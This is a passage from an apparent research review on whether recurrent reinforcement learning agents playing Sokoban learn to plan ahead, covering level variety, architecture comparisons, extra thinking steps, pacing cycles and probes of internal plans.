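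After training on 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on the new levels than on the training levels. For DRC(1,1), this generalization gap was 33.5 points, and it grew much faster as the training set shrank. DRC(3,3) generalized better even though it has about 300,000 more parameters in which to memorize levels. It also uses about three times as much computation. Guez and colleagues found a very similar pattern in Boxworld, a game in which the agent collects coloured keys to open boxes of the same colour and can get stuck by opening the wrong one.

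We can't tell from the size of the gap what kind of solution the network learned. The larger network may have learned a procedure for working out solutions, while the smaller one had too little computation for this and relied on memory. But the larger network may instead have learned better rules of thumb, which should also get worse when levels are scarce. Ten thousand levels contain 640,000 of the 3×3 patches counted earlier, or about 33 examples of each possible kind on average, which may be enough to learn many local rules. A thousand levels provide about three of each.

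The agents trained on 1,000 levels also did worse on their training levels than agents trained on more levels did on theirs. In supervised learning, by contrast, where a network copies correct answers, a smaller training set is usually easier to fit. Guez and colleagues think the difference is due to exploration. A reinforcement learning agent has to find a solution before it can learn from it. A large collection of levels acts as a curriculum, because what the agent learns on easy levels helps it solve harder ones for the first time. With only 1,000 levels, the agent may never solve some of them, so it has no solutions to memorize for those levels.

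Training on fewer levels removes a reason to generalize, but it also makes the game harder to learn. If an agent trained on 1,000 levels didn't look ahead, either change could be responsible. Guez and colleagues partly separated the two by training the same networks to imitate an expert's moves, which requires no exploration. On small datasets, both networks fitted the expert's moves about equally well, but DRC(3,3) predicted them better on new levels. Its advantage in generalization therefore doesn't come only from better exploration.

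### The same levels, different networks

Guez and colleagues also trained several other kinds of network on the unfiltered levels. The table shows the share of new levels each network solved after 20 million and after a billion steps.

| Network | Design | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, with a memory laid out like the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep feedforward network with shortcuts between layers | 14% | 96% |
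| CNN | Feedforward stack of convolutional layers | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Runs a learned model forward and interprets the results | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | Recurrent, with a memory that is a plain list of numbers | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Has the structure of a search tree built in | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Has repeated local updates of position values built in | 12% | 56% |

Weber and colleagues originally reported 90 per cent for I2A, their imagination-augmented agent. Guez and colleagues attribute their own lower figure partly to their fixed training set, since the original agent received newly generated levels throughout training and so could not overfit. Guez and colleagues also trained I2A's model alongside the agent instead of in advance.

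All of these networks trained on the same varied levels, yet after a billion steps the best failed on 1 per cent of new levels and the worst on 44 per cent. Variety alone therefore can't explain the DRC's success. An agent may need some general method to solve varied levels, but the network's design affects whether training finds one. If the DRC does look ahead, its architecture is probably part of the cause, along with the varied levels.

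A built-in planning algorithm did not guarantee success either. The value iteration network (VIN), which has one, suits a simple navigation game in which the agent walks around fixed obstacles on a 32×32 grid. After a million steps, the VIN solved 80 per cent of levels and DRC(3,3) solved 30 per cent. After ten million, the DRC was slightly ahead, at 99 per cent against 97. In Sokoban, where every push changes which routes are open, the VIN came last.

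These networks differ in too many ways for a comparison to reveal which feature matters. The VIN has a published count of about 62,500 parameters and the ResNet 52.6 million, while the flat LSTM receives the board compressed into 200 numbers. Comparisons within the DRC family are easier to interpret. DRC(1,9), which repeats one layer nine times, did worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each, learned more slowly at first but did about equally well in the end. When Guez and colleagues trained both on the medium levels, DRC(9,1) reached 94 per cent after a billion steps and DRC(3,3) 91.5 per cent. Good play therefore doesn't require repeating the same layers within a move. This doesn't show that recurrence is unnecessary, because DRC(9,1) still carries its memory from one move to the next.

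The feedforward networks' results make it hard to infer lookahead from generalization. The ResNet and the CNN solved 96 and 92 per cent of new levels even though they keep no memory between moves. A deep network could in principle look ahead within a single pass, as Guez and colleagues acknowledge, and the ResNet's 27 convolutional layers leave some room for this. That explanation is much less plausible for the small memoryless network they used to select the medium levels, yet this network solved about 95 per cent of ordinary levels. It was a DRC(1,1), with only two encoder layers, one ConvLSTM layer and one layer of 256 units. So few layers could hardly search through long sequences of pushes, so the network probably relied on learned patterns.

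Solving more than 90 per cent of new levels is therefore weak evidence of lookahead. The levels that the simpler networks fail are more informative. The ResNet failed on four times as many unfiltered levels as DRC(3,3), and the best DRC agents solved 95 per cent of the medium levels, which the small memoryless network had failed to solve. The DRC agents may have solved these levels using lookahead that continued from move to move, but a larger network could also have solved them by learning subtler patterns.

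### More boxes than in training

Changing the levels after training can also expose rules that work only on familiar levels. Guez and colleagues tested agents trained with four boxes on levels with up to seven, on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) solved 3.5 percentage points fewer levels than with four, but still solved more than 90 per cent. DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 points and fell below 80 per cent. Weber and colleagues had reported a loss of 34 points for their imagination-augmented agent.

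When a level has more boxes, they block each other more often, so the order in which the agent moves them matters more. An agent that works out this order for each level should cope better than one that relies on rules fitted to four boxes, so DRC(3,3)'s small drop in performance is what one would expect if it looks ahead. But a crowded board still contains many familiar local patterns, so good heuristics could also work on these levels.

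Having an explicit model was evidently not enough to make the imagination-augmented agent extrapolate best, even though the rules for pushing a box are the same with seven boxes as with four. The model may have made more errors on crowded boards, or the network that interprets its predictions may have failed to generalize.

All three agents trained on levels with four boxes, so these differences are again evidence about the networks rather than the variety of the levels. Researchers later edited a DRC so that it could solve much larger boards, which suggests that the original test did not measure everything the network had learned.

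### How much variety other games need

At about the same time, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied the number of training levels in other games. It trained agents to find the goal in random mazes between 3 and 25 squares wide. The agents saw only the 9×9 patch around them, so they needed memory. Even with 20,000 training mazes, they did considerably worse on new ones. The paper suggests that recurrent architectures other than the LSTM might generalize better. With half as many training levels, DRC(3,3) had a small gap between its performance on training levels and new ones, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the agent sees the whole board in Sokoban.

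*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, 16 games with procedurally generated levels. For each game, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and tested them on the full range of levels. Agents trained on few levels overfitted strongly in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, once the number of training levels passed a threshold, adding more also improved performance on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, much as Guez and colleagues do for Sokoban. Larger networks generalized better here too.

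Another experiment removed the randomness in the order of levels. The agent always started on the same first level and moved to the next only if it succeeded. It learned to complete the first several levels in most games, but almost nothing it had learned helped when the order became random.

Procgen shows that deep reinforcement learning agents commonly need thousands of levels to generalize, even outside planning puzzles. Its designers emphasized visual recognition and motor control. An agent can overfit to the backgrounds and layouts of such games, and training on more levels can prevent this without teaching it to plan. So when more Sokoban levels close the generalization gap, learning to look ahead is only one possible reason.

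More recently, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid game called Banyan, in which an agent carries objects around a map and combines or transforms them to make a goal object. They could independently vary the layout of the map, the objects involved, and the "topology", meaning which kinds of steps the recipe requires and in what order. After training, the agent moved on to tasks it had not seen. Its success dropped less at the switch when it had trained with more variety in any of the three.

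Variety in topology had a different effect from variety in layouts or objects. With more topologies, agents coped better with new tasks and, after training on those tasks, had also improved at the original ones. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent can reuse a learned order of steps when only the map or the objects change, whereas each new topology needs its own order. By the same reasoning, a thousand Sokoban layouts that all allow the same strategy may put little pressure on an agent to work out a new solution each time. Sokoban levels also vary in the order in which the agent must move the boxes, which may matter more than variety in layout, and the generator favours solutions that switch between boxes.

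Seth and colleagues also found a disadvantage of variety. They trained agents on ten sets of tasks in succession, each with new layouts and topologies. With 16 layouts and 16 topologies per set, success at the end of each set rose from about 69 per cent on the first to 94 per cent on the last. With 256 of each, it levelled off at about 81 per cent. Meanwhile, success on the first set rose from 77 to 93 per cent, although the agents no longer trained on it. They apparently kept improving at what the tasks had in common but became worse at learning what was specific to each new set. This fits the idea that variety favours general methods, but Seth and colleagues didn't look for plans inside the agents, so we can't tell whether those methods involve lookahead.

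*Witness* (2026), by contrast, concludes that variety in rules matters but variety in level layouts is unnecessary. It trained a model on puzzle games with fixed sets of levels, then tested it on reserved levels with the same rules. The improvements carried over to the reserved levels, and the gap between the two sets did not grow with training. Unlike a DRC, however, the model could already complete some levels before any reinforcement learning. If it began with general puzzle-solving skills, a few levels may have been enough to bring them out. An agent that starts from random weights has to learn those skills from its training levels.

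### More computation for each move

The DRC comparisons change the amount of computation and the number of parameters together. Ghugare and colleagues, whose theorems concerned artificial tasks, designed a small network to vary computation alone. Its main part, the interpolation recurrent unit (IRU), takes the input x and an internal state c and updates the state as follows:

```
f = sigmoid( FORGET(x, tanh(c)) )
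I = tanh( INPUT(x, tanh(c)) )
new c = f × c + (1 − f) × I
```

FORGET and INPUT are learned linear layers, and the sigmoid function keeps f between 0 and 1. If f is 0.9 for some number in the state, the unit keeps 90 per cent of the old value and adds 10 per cent of the new one. The network repeats this update N times with the same weights before it chooses an action, so increasing N adds computation but no parameters. The state starts at zero for every move, so the network, unlike a DRC, can't continue a computation from the previous move.

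The main tests used two puzzles, Boxpick and Lights Out. In Boxpick, an agent on a 6×6 grid picks up boxes and puts them on targets. In one version, three of the four boxes are already on targets during training, but none are in the test. In another, the agent learns to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and must then move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In Lights Out, pressing a switch on a grid flips its neighbours between black and white, and the agent must produce a given pattern. Again, the agent trains on short tasks and is tested on longer ones.

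More updates usually helped, although the benefit often peaked at five. On the hardest tasks, going from one update to ten increased success up to tenfold. Ghugare and colleagues also compared a recurrent network with ten updates against a ResNet with about five times as many parameters and about twice the computation. On the training tasks, the recurrent network reached 72 per cent success on the 4×5 Lights Out grid, against 0.3 per cent for the ResNet, but the two were almost equal on the Boxpick version with neighbouring quarters, at 99.6 and 98.8 per cent. The recurrent network did better than the ResNet on four of the six longer test tasks.

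The ResNet's failures show that more computation isn't always enough. Repeating the same operation seems to be what matters, and this suits puzzles whose solutions consist of similar steps. The kind of operation matters too. When Ghugare and colleagues replaced the recurrent unit with an LSTM, the agent did slightly better, but when they repeated an ordinary residual block instead, it did not benefit in the same way. Of the three, only the residual block lacks gates, and Guez and colleagues similarly found that a DRC without gates was unstable in training.

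A network with more computation might do better because it explores better and so collects more useful data, or because it can learn more from the same data. To separate these explanations, Ghugare and colleagues trained two agents at once on Boxpick. An active agent played the game, and a passive agent learned only from the active agent's experience. The largest improvement came when the passive agent used five updates, even if the active agent used only one and played badly. When the active agent used five updates and the passive agent used one, the passive agent did worse than a one-update agent that collected its own data. More updates for the active agent helped only slightly on training tasks and slightly reduced success on the longer ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from the network's extra computation rather than from better data. The result with the roles reversed is harder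 to interpret, because learning from another agent's experience is difficult in itself.

This is compatible with the exploration problem that Guez and colleagues describe. They changed the number of levels, whereas Ghugare and colleagues changed the computation and kept the range of tasks the same. A set of tasks may give a weak agent enough early successes to collect useful data, even though 1,000 Sokoban levels do not.

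Extra computation also helped most early in an episode. Ghugare and colleagues calculated how much expected reward an agent with five updates would lose by switching to one update for a few moves. The loss was largest in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as most boxes reached their places. A planning agent would show this pattern because there is more to plan at the start, but so would any agent for which crowded or disordered positions are harder to judge.

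Lights Out shows why a benefit from computation is not by itself evidence of lookahead. The order of the presses doesn't matter, and pressing a switch twice has no effect, so solving a set of linear equations gives the solution. A network could repeat a step of such a calculation without representing a sequence of future positions. Boxpick is closer to Sokoban, but its agent lifts the boxes, so they can't get stuck in corners as they can in Sokoban.

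### Does lookahead improve generalization?

The argument from variety assumes that lookahead helps an agent on new levels. Researchers can test this in agents with built-in search by turning the search off. Hamrick and colleagues did so with MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go and two Atari games. They scored each version on a scale from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for the full agent.

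| Use of search beyond one step | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 |
| To compute what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and to choose moves after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Only Go and a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum benefited strongly from search after training. In Sokoban, more search after training gave slightly better results, and an agent that looked only two steps ahead during training still learned a reasonably strong policy. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that Sokoban and other popular environments may not fully test sophisticated reasoning.

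One experiment tested generalization in Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man with procedurally generated mazes. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes played new ones with varying amounts of search. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move and then made the agents much worse, as the model's prediction errors accumulated. Replacing the model with the game's own simulator gave larger improvements, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But performance levelled off far below that of an agent trained on the new mazes, and it fell at 3,125 simulations.

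Even a perfect model did not solve the problem, because MuZero's search also relies on its learned policy and value estimates. In Sokoban, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that used the true simulator to try each of the five possible actions once, then chose the action with the best estimated result. This did much worse than following the policy without search, probably because the value estimates were unreliable for moves that the policy rarely made. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search generalizes only if the policy and value function do, and that it is then unclear whether the agent needs a model.

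Two later papers are more favourable to planning. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, compared MuZero with a similar model-free agent on Procgen, using 500 training levels per game. On new levels, MuZero scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model-free agent scored 0.36. When they also trained the model-free agent to predict five steps ahead, without letting it plan with the predictions, it scored 0.45. Almost two-thirds of MuZero's advantage could therefore come from learning to predict, which presumably gave the network a better internal description of the game. Anand and colleagues also count any use of the model to improve training as planning, and note that looking a single step ahead might be enough in these games.

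They also found that training on more levels improved generalization. Extra training in prediction helped a great deal with 100 or more levels but hardly at all with ten. If this applies to networks without a built-in model, more variety may make it more useful to learn how the environment works. But as the theorems on world models show, a network can learn this without using it to look ahead.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, found a much larger advantage for planning. They trained several model-free methods and one planner on recorded movements through mazes, without rewards. The planner learned to predict the next internal state from the present one and an action. To reach a goal, it searched for a sequence of actions whose predicted states came close to the goal's internal state, and it replanned after every move. It generalized to new mazes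 after training on as few as five layouts, while the model-free methods failed. But in a simpler environment with one fixed layout and plenty of good data, the planner had the lowest success rate, about 80 per cent, compared with 86 to 100 per cent for the other methods.

This planner does not depend on a learned policy or on estimates of future reward, which may explain why it generalized where MuZero did not. It still depends on its learned internal states, which evidently remained useful in new mazes. Sobal and colleagues show that lookahead can greatly reduce the number of layouts an agent needs. This complicates the argument from variety, because if an agent that plans needs only five layouts, then good generalization from few layouts would be better evidence of lookahead than good generalization from 900,000. Lookahead can also work without many layouts, at least when designers have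 built it in, though a network may still need many layouts to discover it.

Search also helps on the hardest Sokoban levels. Guez and colleagues report that DRC(9,1), after training on medium levels, solved 80 per cent of the hard set in less than 48 minutes. A tree search that used DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94 per cent but took ten hours. Given enough time, a weaker network with tree search can therefore do better than a stronger one without it. Hamrick and colleagues found that search had only a small effect in Sokoban, perhaps partly because their agent already played well, solving 97 per cent of levels.

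Another reason not to apply the MuZero results directly to the DRC is that MuZero's policy may have gained most of the benefit of search by the end of training, whereas the DRC never has search results to learn from. If the DRC can look ahead at all, its computation before each move could help it more than search helps a trained MuZero.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to train the same network on few and on many levels and then measure the plans inside it. Guez and colleagues varied the number of levels but measured only success. Bush and colleagues measured plans but used only one set of levels. They followed a DRC through training and found that it began to represent plans at about the time it began to benefit from extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this benefit appeared within 70 million training steps, or at least 580,000 episodes, so the agent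 may not yet have played every level once. Neither result shows what would have happened with 10,000 levels.

The obvious experiment is to train several copies of DRC(3,3), each on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels, and use probes and interventions on all of them. The tests would have to use new levels, because an agent that had memorized the solution to a familiar level might also represent its next moves. The agents would also need to be about equally skilled, since those trained on 1,000 levels might otherwise have weaker plans simply because they had learned less. Training all of them to imitate the same expert would reduce this problem but change the question, because an expert that plans might teach them to plan.

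If agents trained on few levels represented plans on new levels as clearly as agents trained on many, having many different levels would not be the main cause of lookahead. The length and difficulty of the puzzles might then be enough, as Hubinger and colleagues' maze example suggests. One could test this by comparing agents trained on a small set of very hard levels with agents trained on a large set of easy ones. If equally skilled agents represented plans more clearly after training on more levels, that would be the first direct evidence that variety produces lookahead.

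## Experiments that give trained agents extra time to think

Guez and colleagues expected that extra time to think would help an agent that plans, but would do little for one that applies rules of thumb, because it has its answer almost immediately. They tested this on networks they had already trained, changing only the computing time and keeping the weights and levels the same.

Guez and colleagues replaced the agent's first actions in each episode with up to ten no-ops, which leave the board unchanged. The network received the same image at each of these thinking steps and carried its hidden state from one to the next. For DRC(3,3), each thinking step adds three ticks, or nine more layers of computation. They tested five networks trained on the unfiltered levels, each on the same 5,000 medium levels. With the extra time, the DRC networks solved about five percentage points more of these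 levels, while a flat LSTM did not improve.

Memory alone is therefore not enough for an agent to benefit from extra time. But the flat LSTM is a weak comparison, because even a larger version solved only 74 per cent of the unfiltered levels. The flat LSTM may have learned too little about Sokoban for more time to help.

### What six extra steps change

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 points, and the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The second half of training, a billion steps, had raised the network's success rate without thinking steps from 70.4 to 76.6 per cent, so six thinking steps improved it by about three-quarters as much. Bush and colleagues trained a separate DRC, which also solved more medium and hard levels when they gave it up to five thinking steps.

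Extra thinking time improves performance overall but worsens it on some levels. The table compares the results of Taufeeque and colleagues' network on the same levels with six thinking steps and with none.

| Result | Share of medium levels |
| --- | --- |
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.9% |
| Solved only without thinking steps | 2.2% |
| Solved both times, with more reward after thinking | 19.0% |
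| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.2% |
| Solved both times, with less reward after thinking | 5.3% |
| Failed both times | 16.5% |

With the extra time, the network solved 29 per cent of the levels it would otherwise have failed, but failed 3 per cent of those it would otherwise have solved. A conventional search program would not normally lose a solution by running for longer. The network may do so because it rarely receives the same board many times in a row during training, so its hidden state can drift to unfamiliar values. Some recurrent networks trained on mazes keep improving when they run for far longer than in training, but the DRC's gain levels off after about six steps.

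Levels that took more thinking steps to solve tended to have longer optimal solutions. We would expect this if the network extends a plan piece by piece. DRC(1,1) also benefits from thinking steps, but the levels that took it more steps to solve did not have longer solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller network can plan only a limited distance ahead.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the number of thinking steps the DRC needed on each level with the number of positions A* expanded to solve it. Expanding a position means generating the positions one move away, and A* always expands the most promising position it has found. It ranks positions by the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves remaining, here the total distance from each box to its nearest target. If the DRC searched in a similar way, it should need more steps on levels where A* expands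 more positions. The researchers report no correlation, although the caption to their plot mentions a weak one. The DRC therefore probably doesn't imitate A*. It could still be searching with a better estimate, or examining many possibilities at once, since its thinking time would then depend on other features of the level.

A few levels need much more time. The DRC's output layers work only on a 10×10 board, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them and tested the network on published collections of levels, some of them much larger, with between 2 and 128 thinking steps. On most collections, two to four steps helped a little and more steps didn't help further. For example, two steps raised the success rate on a collection of 61 small levels made for children from 86.9 to 93.4 per cent, a gain of four levels. But the network solved one large level only with 32 or more steps and another only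 with 128. It solved a third with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more. The gains for whole collections are somewhat overstated, because they are based on the best result over all the thinking times tried.

### Greedy first moves

To see what the extra time changes, Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without any. Without thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early on these levels, and much earlier than it did on average. With six thinking steps, it placed the first three boxes later. Across all levels, thinking steps hardly changed when it placed these boxes.

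One example resembles the small level with two boxes in a corridor. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes one box a single square to the right. When it tries to bring a second box to its target, it blocks the route of a third. With thinking steps, it begins with the second box, which leaves enough room for the others.

Pushing a box too soon is a common way to fail, so some early placement is expected on levels chosen because the agent had failed them. But the extra time helped the agent solve three times as many levels as it caused the agent to fail. If it had merely changed the agent's moves at random, it should have caused about as many failures as successes, or more, because the agent already solved more levels than it failed. Most likely, the agent sometimes makes an attractive first push before it has worked out the consequences, and the thinking steps give it time to work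 them out.

*Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues' (2024) article describing the work for a wider audience, adds that the fourth box reached its target sooner on the rescued levels. This is weaker evidence of better planning than it seems, because the agent failed all of these levels without thinking steps. It never had four boxes on targets in those runs, so there is no real time to compare.

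Training might favour some greedy behaviour. FAR AI, the research organization where the team did this work, suggested in a post about the paper that solving fewer levels but solving them faster can earn more reward, because the agent loses 0.1 points at every step. In the level with two boxes in a corridor, the agent could gain two steps of computing time by moving up and back down before choosing which box to push. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the correct route is worth about 8.0 at the start, or about 7.4 if the agent makes this detour first. The fatal push is worth about −2.2. Even if the detour guaranteed the right choice, it would be worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise make the fatal push more than about 6.5 per cent of the time.

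By the end of training, the network fails only 0.7 per cent of the unfiltered test levels. It would therefore lose reward by delaying on every level, but can gain reward by delaying on the few where it is likely to fail.

### How the benefit changes during training

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of extra thinking time throughout training by subtracting the success rate with no thinking steps from the rate with eight. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training on both medium and hard levels. After that, it shrank on medium levels but kept growing on hard ones.

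They offer two reasons for the decline on medium levels. These levels become easier for the network as it improves, so it needs less time, and it also learns to gain time for itself when it needs to. A simpler reason is that fewer failures remain for extra time to fix. The network failed 52 per cent of medium levels after 100 million steps but only 23 per cent at the end. None of these reasons suggests that the network lost its ability to use extra time, and the growing benefit on hard levels is evidence that it didn't.

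Training made extra thinking time more useful on the hard levels. On the easier levels, the benefit may have fallen because the network gradually replaced slow computation with quick rules, much as MuZero's policy absorbed the results of its search.

Giving thinking steps to agents trained on 1,000 or 10,000 levels would be a simple test of whether the benefit depends on variety, and it would not require probes. However, an agent that had learned too little to play well might fail to benefit for that reason alone.

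### Walking in circles

The agent can also give itself extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often walks around and returns to where it started before pushing anything, which they call pacing. They measured pacing by counting cycles, sequences of moves that begin and end with exactly the same board. Their version of the game has four actions for moving and none for waiting. Each step of a cycle carries the usual 0.1-point penalty and brings the solution no closer, but it gives the network three more ticks.

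On the medium levels, the network went through 13,702 cycles, not counting overlapping ones that revisited the same positions. Most came near the start of an episode, which is also when thinking steps help. Giving the network six thinking steps first removed about 75 per cent of the cycles in the first five steps of play.

They then tested cycles at any point in an episode. Whenever the agent was about to begin a cycle of N steps, they gave it N thinking steps instead. In 87 per cent of cases, it did not start another cycle immediately afterwards, and in 82 per cent it started none during the next N steps. Standing still could usually replace the cycle, so the agent had probably gained from the extra computation and not from moving.

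Results from a probe that predicts the direction of future box pushes also link cycles to unfinished plans. The probe's F1 score, which measures how well its predictions match what the agent goes on to do, was 51 per cent at the start of a cycle and 68 per cent elsewhere. The score then rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles and by 0.84 points per step in other levels at similar times.

Taufeeque and colleagues emphasize that plans change about 60 per cent faster during cycles. But a plan with a score of 51 per cent also has more room to improve. Per step, the plans closed roughly 2.9 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect score during cycles and 2.6 per cent at other times. These rates are nearly the same, so walking in circles apparently doesn't make the network plan faster. The agent's tendency to walk in circles when its plan is poor is more informative.

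To find out whether the agent would wait if it could, Taufeeque and colleagues added a no-op action to the game, with a smaller penalty than a move, and trained a DRC with it. The total number of steps in cycles stayed the same, but more of them were no-ops, so the agent had replaced some of its walking with waiting.

### Other explanations

Thinking steps remove most of the agent's cycles, which should not happen if all cycles were accidents unrelated to computing time. Some cycles are surely mistakes, though. On one training level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for another box, then swaps them again, and repeats this indefinitely. Thinking steps remove only about 60 per cent of DRC(1,1)'s cycles, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that more of its cycles are accidental.

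Another explanation, that the agent dithers, is harder to rule out. An agent whose plan is still changing might set off in one direction and then turn back, without having learned to do so to gain time. In a level that Taufeeque and colleagues built with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, then returned and went left. Dithering would explain why cycles begin when plans are poor and why thinking steps prevent them. It would also explain why a probe could hardly detect whether the agent was in a cycle. The probe's F1 score was 31 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for answering "yes" every time.

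The experiment that reduced the penalty for no-ops is better evidence that training rewards the delay itself. An agent that was merely dithering would have no obvious reason to stand still during its cycles when the penalty for standing still fell. But Taufeeque and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that the network paces deliberately. Training could have made the network more likely to choose moves that change nothing in positions where it has no clear plan, without the network representing that it needs more time.

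Thinking steps might also help for a reason unrelated to planning. A recurrent network starts each episode with the same hidden state and may need a few steps before this state reaches the values it usually has during play. The first thinking steps would provide that time, which would explain why most of the gain comes within six steps and why thinking is most useful at the start.

Several results suggest that thinking steps do more than let the hidden state settle. Levels with longer solutions needed more thinking steps, although settling time should not depend much on solution length. A few levels needed 32 or 128 steps, far more than the network needs to begin playing well. Thinking steps could also replace cycles in the middle of an episode, long after the hidden state had left its starting value. Settling may still account for part of the gain. One could test this by showing the network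 a different level during the thinking steps and switching to the real one just before its first move. If this helped as much as showing the real level, the gain would come from settling alone.

In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) used only reward to train a Boxoban agent that keeps no memory between moves, so it has to begin its computation afresh each time. The agent is a transformer that applies the same block of layers to the board repeatedly, stopping when its action probabilities almost cease to change or after 16 loops. In levels that the agent went on to solve, the number of loops rose from about six when one push remained to more than ten when 19 remained, whereas it should be similar for every position if it only reflected a general settling time. In levels that the agent failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to the number of pushes remaining.

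Rusch and colleagues also trained probes to predict the pushes in an optimal solution. For the next push, accuracy rose from 50 per cent after one loop to 75 per cent after 16. For the sixteenth push ahead, it rose only from 27 to 30 per cent, but a probe given only the encoded board reached 16 per cent. The first loop therefore produced some information about distant pushes, and later loops mainly improved predictions of the nearest ones. This fits a process that forms a rough plan and then refines its first steps. However, positions with many pushes left also tend to be more complicated, and a network that recognized patterns instead of planning might need more loops for them too.

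A commenter on FAR AI's post objected more generally that the DRC might use the extra steps to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper feedforward network would, without considering any future moves. Success rates can't exclude this possibility. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when a DRC and a ResNet did equally well on easier levels, they also did about equally well on harder ones, so the harder levels give no sign that the DRC uses a method the ResNet lacks.

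But a deeper feedforward network could also look ahead, so the objection depends on what the additional layers compute. The greedy first pushes and the longer solutions suggest that these layers compute the consequences of moves, but decoding the plan at each tick and changing it provides stronger evidence.

### Planning while acting

Thinking steps separate computation from action, but in ordinary play the DRC does both at once, so it can start walking with an incomplete plan and finish the plan on the way. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much computation such an agent needs before each move.

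They built ConvLSTM agents modelled on the DRC, but without repeated ticks. Each agent passes the board through L layers once per move. Every layer contains E parallel modules, called experts, with d channels each. If C(d) is the amount of computation in one expert, the total for each move is approximately

```
W = L × E × C(d)
```

An agent with fewer layers can therefore have more or wider experts for the same total. Anokhin and colleagues trained agents with different numbers of layers at three values of W. Half kept their hidden state between moves, and the other half reset it at every move. The table shows the share of unfiltered test levels they solved after 50 million training steps, at the smallest and largest amounts of computation.

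| Layers | Small, state kept | Small, no state kept | Large, state kept | Large, no state kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

Agents that kept their state between moves needed only two to four layers and did worse with more. Agents that didn't keep it needed at least eight layers, and with the most computation they still improved slightly at 16. The agent can see the whole Sokoban board, so it doesn't need memory to know where the boxes are. The benefit of keeping state must therefore come from reusing earlier computation.

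Part of what carries over may be basic. Because the filters move information only one square per layer, a one-layer agent needs several moves to relate a box to a distant target. This probably explains much of the difference between 4.6 and 96.2 per cent for the one-layer agents. An agent must combine information from the whole board to plan a long push, but it would also need to do so to apply a rule about distant boxes.

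The recurrent agents with 8 or 16 layers may also have done badly because they were hard to train. Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that learning signals may not pass well through many layers repeated over many moves. Depth alone was not the problem, because the agents without carried state continued to benefit from more layers. Two versions of a simpler type of network differed only in whether the previous move's result was fed back in, and the version with feedback also needed fewer layers.

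To look at planning more directly, they trained probes to predict which way the agent would later move at each square. They tuned the probes so that about 93 per cent of the predicted directions were correct, then measured what share of the agent's future moves the probes found. At first, the probes found more of these moves in a four-layer agent than in a two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves. A one-layer agent also narrowed the gap to an eight-layer agent, but did not close it.

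The two-layer agent therefore seems to do some of its planning over several moves, where the four-layer agent does it before the first move. This usually works because most solutions begin with some walking, and the first few steps are often the same whichever box the agent will push first. Even without thinking steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent took more than six moves on average to put its first box on a target, so it had run its network more than six times on average by then. Planning while walking along a useful route also doesn't delay the reward, so Hanna and Corrado's argument against thinking doesn't apply.

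Planning on the way is riskier when a harmful push is available immediately, as in the corridor level, where the agent starts right beside the wrong box. The comparison of plans can't show how much this hurts the two-layer agent, because Anokhin and colleagues used only the 906 test levels that every agent in the comparison solved. This excludes any level where starting with an incomplete plan led to failure. There can't have been many such levels, because the two agents had almost identical success rates on the unfiltered set, but that set is easy. Medium and hard levels would be a better test, because that is where the DRC makes its greedy first pushes and where extra thinking time helps it.

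## Reading and editing the plan in the hidden state

Extra thinking time helps the DRC, but we can't tell from success rates what the network computes during that time. To find out, Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. used linear probes to follow the agent's plan from tick to tick, then edited the plan and observed how the agent behaved.

### Two maps of future moves

Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for. Since both Sokoban and the DRC's memory work square by square, Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan might take the form of labels on individual squares, and they chose two labels to test. A square's "agent approach direction" is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto that square. Its "box push direction" is the direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never.

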